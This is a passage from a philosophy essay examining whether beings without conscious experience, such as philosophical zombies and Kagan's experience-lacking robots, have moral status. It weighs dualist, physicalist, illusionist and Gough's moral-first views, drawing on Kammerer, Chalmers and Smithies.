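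Excluding participants who doubt the stipulation could bias the results, because people who easily accept that a pleading mother feels nothing may be unusual in other ways. They may be less moved by pleas in general, or they may already hold that only experience matters and so have little reason to dwell on the robots' other qualities. A majority against the robots could then reflect who remained in the sample more than what people think of beings without experience. It would be better to give different participants more or less convincing explanations of why the robots lack experience and see whether sympathy for them falls as belief in the explanation rises.

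## Check which view of consciousness the verdict assumes

A reader can be certain that a zombie feels nothing but unclear about what it lacks. A dualist thinks experience is something beyond the workings of the brain, so she imagines a being that has all those workings but no experience. A physicalist thinks experience consists in some of those workings, so on her view a being without experience must lack some process or arrangement that we have. Both may say that the zombie matters less, but they are judging beings that lack different things, and the verdict may be better justified for one than for the other.

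Zombie stories may push both readers towards the dualist's picture. Frankish compares philosophical zombies with film zombies, which walk and eat but are dead inside. While watching, the audience goes along with a theory on which living bodies contain an animating essence that a zombie's bite can drain away. He thinks the philosopher's zombie likewise encourages people to adopt a theory on which consciousness is an essence separate from everything the brain does. If he is right, a reader's verdict may depend on a theory that she picked up from the case and would reject if someone stated it openly. Frankish doesn't test this, but a reader can test it on herself by judging the case again under a different theory of consciousness.

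### An ingredient or an arrangement

The philosopher who started the online discussion of Kagan's robots gave an argument that works like such a test.

1. Suppose that being conscious is just having the shared store of global workspace theory.
2. Then a being without experience only lacks that arrangement.
3. Considered by itself, the arrangement doesn't seem all that important.
4. So it is hard to see why a being that lacked it, but had plans, friends and knowledge, should lack all moral importance.

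The philosopher thinks that treating consciousness as special makes most sense if dualism is true, because consciousness would then be different in kind from everything else. If consciousness is one algorithm among many, it is harder to defend a sharp moral line between the minds that run it and the minds that don't.

A commenter objected that we use the word "consciousness" for something distinctive, so we would have reason to doubt a theory that identified it with an unremarkable pattern. The philosopher conceded that the argument applies mainly to the more radical physicalists.

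Step 3 also has a problem that doesn't depend on the choice of theory. It relies on judging the arrangement from an engineer's description, and hardly anything looks important when described that way. If the workspace theory is true, a toothache or a widow's grief is a central store with certain contents. Plans and friendships look just as unimportant in these terms, since on a functionalist account a desire is also a pattern of causes and effects. The reasoning would count against agency as much as against experience, and anyone who uses it only against experience needs to explain why.

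The argument shows that a physicalist who gives the verdict has to provide an explanation that a dualist can more easily supply, but it doesn't show that the verdict is wrong. The stronger her verdict, the more she has to explain. If she says only that the zombie matters less, the shared store has to make some moral difference. If she says that the zombie doesn't matter at all, she has to explain why rerouting some messages would take a person from full moral status to none.

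The reader could test her verdict by supposing that scientists have proved the workspace theory. On one track is a human, and on the other are five people from a planet where the parts of a brain send messages directly to one another rather than through a workspace. The five have the dread, plans and pleas of the woman who was going to die on Friday, at least in the functional sense. If the reader sends the trolley towards them as readily as before, her verdict doesn't need dualism. If she now hesitates, she may have been picturing consciousness as an extra ingredient that the zombies lacked. But she may also hesitate because she no longer believes that the five feel nothing, so she should check that too.

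### If nobody has what the zombie lacks

Illusionists hold that phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist but only seems to. They accept that people are in the states we call pain and joy, but deny that these states have the felt qualities they seem to have when we introspect.

Frankish, an illusionist, doesn't believe in the kind of consciousness that zombies lack, so he says that in a sense we are zombies. He finds it ridiculous to infer that we have no feelings and cannot suffer. Galen Strawson has drawn a similar inference from Dennett's view, writing that if Dennett is right, no one has ever really suffered.

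Illusionism produces an argument against the consciousness requirement.

1. Nobody has experience as philosophers describe it.
2. So every human resembles a zombie in that respect.
3. If moral status requires experience as philosophers describe it, no human has moral status.
4. Humans do have moral status.
5. So the requirement is false, or "experience" in it has to mean something that humans do have, such as a certain kind of functional state.

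Either way out undermines the verdict about an exact duplicate. If the requirement is false, the verdict is misleading. If "experience" refers to a functional state, the duplicate is in that state too, so it meets the requirement and matters as much as its twin.

In *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness*, Kammerer considers whether an illusionist has to accept step 4 and describes three positions she could take.

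- On the nihilist option, only phenomenal states could give anything value. Since there are none, nothing in the world is good or bad in itself.
- On the moderate option, phenomenal states would have value if they existed, but other things have value too.
- On the conservative option, phenomenal states are not a source of value even in imagination, so denying that they exist changes much less.

The nihilist option takes the strongest zombie verdict at face value. Kammerer asks readers to imagine a world physically identical to ours but without experience, and suspects that a number of them will think it doesn't matter whether that world exists. An illusionist believes that this world is our own. If she shares this reaction, she has to conclude that her children's lives don't matter either. Kammerer doesn't assume that nihilism is false, and says his own intuitions about the zombie world aren't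 particularly clear.

The moderate option goes with the milder verdict that a zombie matters, but less than a conscious human. An illusionist who gives this verdict has to say that pain is not as bad as people think, and so perhaps that torture and factory farming are not as bad either. She could avoid this only by claiming that something else in us supplies exactly the value phenomenal states would have supplied. Kammerer thinks this would be an "amazing coincidence".

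Suppose someone gives a zombie a tenth of a conscious human's moral weight. If she then becomes an illusionist, she should conclude that real people have a tenth of the weight she used to give them. Her choices between real people would stay the same, because everyone's weight shrinks by the same factor. But people would count for less relative to things whose value never depended on experience, such as an ancient forest, if she thinks forests have such value.

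Kammerer tests whether a being without experience can be badly off with the case of Piotr, who wakes every night and spends an hour in the worst pain imaginable. He can't move or speak, and in the morning he has no memory of the pain or any other trace of it. Zombie Piotr goes through the same physical and functional states each night. He judges that everything is awful and strongly wants it to stop, but feels nothing. Kammerer thinks some people would feel a kind of empathy for him and regard his state as bad, though not necessarily as bad as Piotr's.

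This is a better test than Kagan's story in one way. Zombie Piotr shows no outward sign of suffering and nobody else has a stake in what happens to him, so a reader who still thinks his nights are bad can't be responding to a cry or a pleading mother. But the reader may still be imagining pain that he doesn't feel, since it is hard to think of someone judging that everything is awful without imagining why.

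The argument from illusionism has force only for people who accept step 1, and Kammerer describes illusionism as a minority view. Others can reverse the argument, as Strawson in effect does, and treat the fact that people really suffer as proof that illusionism is false.

A defender of the requirement can also say that she never meant to endorse a philosopher's description of experience. She could be right that moral status requires experience and wrong about what experience is, just as people who believed water was an element were right that plants need it. I think this reply saves the requirement, but the exact duplicate can no longer be used as evidence for it. If "experience" means whatever we really have when we are in pain, and illusionists are right about what that is, the duplicate has it too. The reader who judged that the duplicate matters less was then wrong to think it lacked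 experience.

### Physicalists who keep experience

Most physicalists are not illusionists and think pain is real and physical. Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience*, gives two arguments that they too should stop resting moral status on experience. He uses "sentience" for the capacity to have any experience, whether pleasant, painful or neither. He thinks any plausible physicalism implies that experience is not as it seems from the inside, since it seems to be more than brain processes.

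One argument against basing moral status on experience concerns borderline creatures. A physicalist identifies human experience with some process in the human brain. An octopus will have a process that resembles it in some ways and differs in others, and there may be no fact about whether the resemblance is close enough. In that case, even complete knowledge of the octopus's brain wouldn't settle the question, and we would have to decide whether to call its process "experience". Kammerer thinks an animal's moral status can't depend on how we decide to use a word, and concludes that experience is a poor basis for moral status.

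Kammerer's other argument is that if introspection misleads us about what pain is, we should be wary of relying on it to judge pain's value. The badness of pain seems beyond doubt because anyone can attend to a toothache and notice that it is bad. This direct access made it look safer than other moral impressions, some of which have turned out to be wrong. Most ancient Greeks, he says, seem to have thought that slavery wasn't bad in itself. Kammerer allows that his argument may only weaken our justification for thinking that pain is bad, leaving it on a par with our other moral impressions.

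Dualists can resist both arguments by saying that there is always a fact about whether a creature is conscious, and that introspection shows experience as it really is. Physicalists who want to keep experience at the centre of ethics need other replies. Leonard Dung has defended the moral importance of sentience against both arguments, and Kammerer (2024) has replied to him in *Sentientism Still Under Threat*.

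A physicalist can answer the argument about borderline creatures by accepting that moral status has borderline cases too. A child doesn't become responsible for her actions on any particular day, yet responsibility may well depend on maturity. Kammerer admits that some philosophers would accept indeterminate moral status and that he hasn't fully defended his premise. The argument also doesn't affect the zombie case directly, because the zombie is by stipulation not a borderline case.

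The argument about introspection is harder to answer. People who thought foul air caused malaria were wrong about what the disease was but right that it was bad. Introspection might likewise mislead us about the nature of pain but not about its badness. Kammerer anticipates this objection and replies that anyone who makes it needs a reason to trust introspection about value in particular. He also thinks we infer that pain is bad from our concept of it, so if we find that nothing fits the concept, we lose our reason for thinking pain is bad.

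But his alternative has similar problems. He suggests giving more weight to desires, which he thinks vary along many dimensions. Desire, like experience, comes in degrees, and there may be no fact about whether a snail wants anything. Our own desires also seem important partly because of how hunger, longing and fear feel. If introspection is unreliable about pain, it is not obvious that we can trust it about desire.

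Even if a physicalist can answer Kammerer, that answer supports the zombie verdict less than it supports the belief that pain is bad. Attending to a toothache might reveal that the toothache matters, but it can't reveal that a being without any experience doesn't matter, because that depends on whether anything else a being might have could make it matter.

A reader who is unsure about dualism can still estimate what her verdict is worth. Take the background section's invented figures, on which people give the verdict 80% of the time if the requirement is true and either 20% or 60% of the time if it is false. Suppose that the 20% applies if dualism is true and the 60% if physicalism is true, because people would then picture a missing ingredient and react to its absence anyway. If she thinks dualism and physicalism equally likely, and the requirement equally likely on either, the rate for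 a false requirement averages 40%. Starting from even odds, the verdict raises the probability of the requirement to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67.

That is about halfway between the 0.80 she would reach if she were sure of dualism and the 0.57 if she were sure of physicalism. On these figures, most of the support she gets from the verdict comes from the chance that dualism is true.

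### Whether anything can mean something to a zombie

If somebody could explain why moral status requires experience, the requirement wouldn't have to rest on verdicts alone. Chalmers tries to do this. He suggests that a being has moral status because things can go well or badly for it, and that this is possible only for a conscious being.

The obvious way to defend the second claim is to say that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse. Chalmers rejects this because two people could have the same experiences while one of them was deceived about her whole life, and she would be worse off. But if satisfied desires, knowledge or friendship also count, it is less clear why a being without experience couldn't have a good life. He answers that consciousness gives these things their value for someone. Nothing is genuinely meaningful to a being without consciousness, he suggests, so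 nothing is genuinely valuable to it either. He calls this explanation speculative.

Whether it adds anything depends on what "meaningful to" means. Consider the duplicate whose brother is ill.

If something is meaningful to a being when it shapes her plans, holds her attention and gives her reasons she can explain, then her brother's recovery is meaningful to the duplicate and Chalmers's claim is false. If something is meaningful to a being only when she is conscious of caring about it, then nothing is meaningful to the duplicate, but that already follows from the stipulation that the duplicate has no experience. A reader who is unsure whether the duplicate matters would then have no more reason to accept the explanation than the verdict.

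Chalmers offers an optional addition: consciousness may acquaint us with things, meaning that it puts us in direct contact with them, and things may have to be present to us in this way before they can be valuable to us. This does more than restate the verdict, because philosophers use acquaintance in theories of knowledge for reasons unrelated to ethics. But many of them think that we are acquainted only with our own experiences. If they are right, a woman isn't acquainted with her brother or his recovery, so acquaintance can't be what makes his recovery valuable to her. Acquaintance also seems to have very little value when its object is trivial, such as a slight breeze on one's arm.

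The zombie verdict also supports Chalmers's explanation more than the explanation supports the verdict. Chalmers says that his intuitions about moral status are often clearer than his intuitions about how well a life can go, and are often his best guide to them. He adds that one reason to doubt that a good life requires consciousness is that zombies might be capable of one. So he needs to settle the zombie case before he can be confident in his explanation of it. An explanation can still make a set of verdicts more credible by fitting them together, but here it adds little independent evidence for the zombie verdict.

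The philosopher from the online discussion similarly thinks that pleasures, desires and achievements matter only if someone witnesses them, but considers it an open question whether anyone can justify this intuition, especially without dualism.

### Adding a little experience

According to the argument from zombies, the zombie matters less because it lacks experience. If the total lack of experience is what counts, giving the zombie some experience should make a difference. The philosopher proposes adding a constant, bare experience of blue to a life otherwise like a zombie's, with its friendships, virtue and learning. Smithies instead removes the rest of the life, imagining a blob on the ocean floor that occasionally experiences brightness and nothing else.

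| Being | What goes on in its life | What it experiences | What philosophers say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zombie | Plans, friendships, learning | Nothing | Chalmers: somewhat inclined to think it doesn't matter |
| Zombie with blue | The same | Constant blue | The philosopher: no different from a zombie in what matters |
| Ocean-floor blob | Nothing | Brightness now and then | Smithies: no moral status; Chalmers: perhaps partial status |

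Smithies judges that the blob has no interests and that nothing we did could make its life go better or worse. Chalmers is somewhat inclined to disagree, because any experience may involve some kind of meaning or acquaintance. But he says this intuition is much weaker than the others and may be wrong. If he had to exclude the blob, he would say that a being has moral status if it can consciously feel, think or act.

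Neither case refutes the consciousness requirement, which says that experience is necessary, not that any experience is enough. The zombie could matter less because it has no experience at all, even if giving it only the experience of seeing a patch of blue would not help. Similarly, an orchestra needs players to perform a symphony, but one triangle player isn't enough.

The cases do show that "it has no experience" is too coarse a reason. A reader who would let the trolley kill five zombies that experience blue as readily as five that experience nothing doesn't attach much importance to experience as such. She cares about a particular kind of experience, or about how experience relates to the rest of a life. She can find out which by imagining that the zombie becomes conscious of its brother's face, then of its wish to see him, and then of its disappointment when the train is late. The point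 at which the reader changes her mind indicates what she thinks the original zombie lacked.

Chalmers is somewhat attracted to the view that experience of any kind gives a being partial moral status and conscious thought gives it full status. On that view the blob and the zombie with blue both have partial status, since both have experience but no conscious thoughts. A reader who could save only one would probably choose the zombie, the woman with the train ticket. If the reader would do so for the woman's own sake, the reader gives some weight to plans and attachments even when a being isn't conscious of having them.

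The case of the zombie with a blue experience assumes dualism. If the zombie is an exact physical duplicate of a conscious person, it says whatever that person says, so it never mentions the blue and would deny that everything has a blue experience behind it. The blue has no connection to the part of the zombie that dreads Friday. A physicalist can't add an experience without changing the brain, so she would have to imagine, for example, a small workspace containing only blue, alongside a mind that takes no notice of it. On that description, it is hardly surprising that the blue makes no difference.

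### If moral status comes first

All the explanations so far assume that facts about experience help settle facts about moral status. Gough (2024), in *Phenomenal consciousness and moral status*, instead defends what he calls the moral option, the view that a being's moral status partly determines whether it is conscious. On this view, nothing can be conscious without moral status, although some things, such as a person in a coma or perhaps a rainforest, may have moral status without being conscious.

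He distinguishes two ways this could work. A being's moral status might be one of the facts that make it conscious. Or physical facts alone might make it conscious, with moral facts explaining why those physical facts are the ones that count. In the same way, facts about shape and heat resistance may settle whether an object is a teapot, while facts about how people make tea explain why those features count.

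Gough's main argument comes from the debate about whether fish feel pain. Scientists on both sides largely agree about what fish do when injured, including that they will give something up to get painkillers. They disagree about how much like us a fish has to be before we count its state as pain. Gough points out that giving something up for a painkiller doesn't help an animal avoid damage, so researchers can't be looking for this behavior on the grounds that the function of pain is to avoid damage. He concludes that they look for features that would matter morally.

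The fish research has a simpler explanation. In humans, willingness to give something up to end a state is good evidence that the state feels bad, so researchers who want to know what fish feel have reason to look for the same willingness in fish, whatever their views on ethics. The fish debate therefore gives the moral option only modest support, and Gough admits that his view is counterintuitive.

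On Gough's preferred version, a conscious being is one that deserves a certain kind of empathy, in which we imagine its inner life and its feelings move us. An author who says that a zombie has no experience is in effect telling readers that it doesn't deserve this empathy. Readers then refuse to imagine its inner life, so it seems to matter less. Gough accepts that we can conceive of such a zombie but is inclined to deny that one is possible.

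If Gough is right, the zombie verdict is not independent evidence for the requirement. He thinks that consciousness probably requires a point of view and the capacity for the right kinds of states, as well as moral status. An exact duplicate has the same brain as its twin, so it presumably has the first two. If it still isn't conscious, it must lack moral status. Whoever stipulates that the zombie isn't conscious has therefore implicitly stipulated that it lacks its twin's moral status. Similarly, if someone described an exact copy of a valid contract and stipulated that the copy was void, everyone would agree that the parties didn't have to honour it, but their agreement wouldn't show what makes a contract binding.

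This would affect the third step of the argument from zombies, that the zombie matters less because it lacks experience. Readers would be right that experience and moral status go together but wrong about which explains which. People would give the same verdict about a single case on either view, so the verdict can't show which view is correct. The experiments noted earlier found that greater moral concern for a being leads people to attribute more of a mind to it. This finding concerns how people judge minds and doesn't show that moral status makes anything conscious, but it means that readers' sense of which explains which may be unreliable.

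She can check whether her own idea of experience already includes moral status by returning to the blob. If she agrees with Smithies that it is conscious but doesn't matter, she can think of experience without thinking of moral status, and her verdict on the zombie did not simply follow from the stipulation that it has no experience. Gough argues that a similar being, which perceives the world richly but has no interests, does have a kind of moral status, because if it ever came to be in pain, the pain would matter directly. A reader who accepts this has to use "moral status" for something much weaker than mattering now for one's own sake. The zombie's lack of moral status in that weaker sense may follow from its lack of experience, but the trolley cases concern the ordinary sense.
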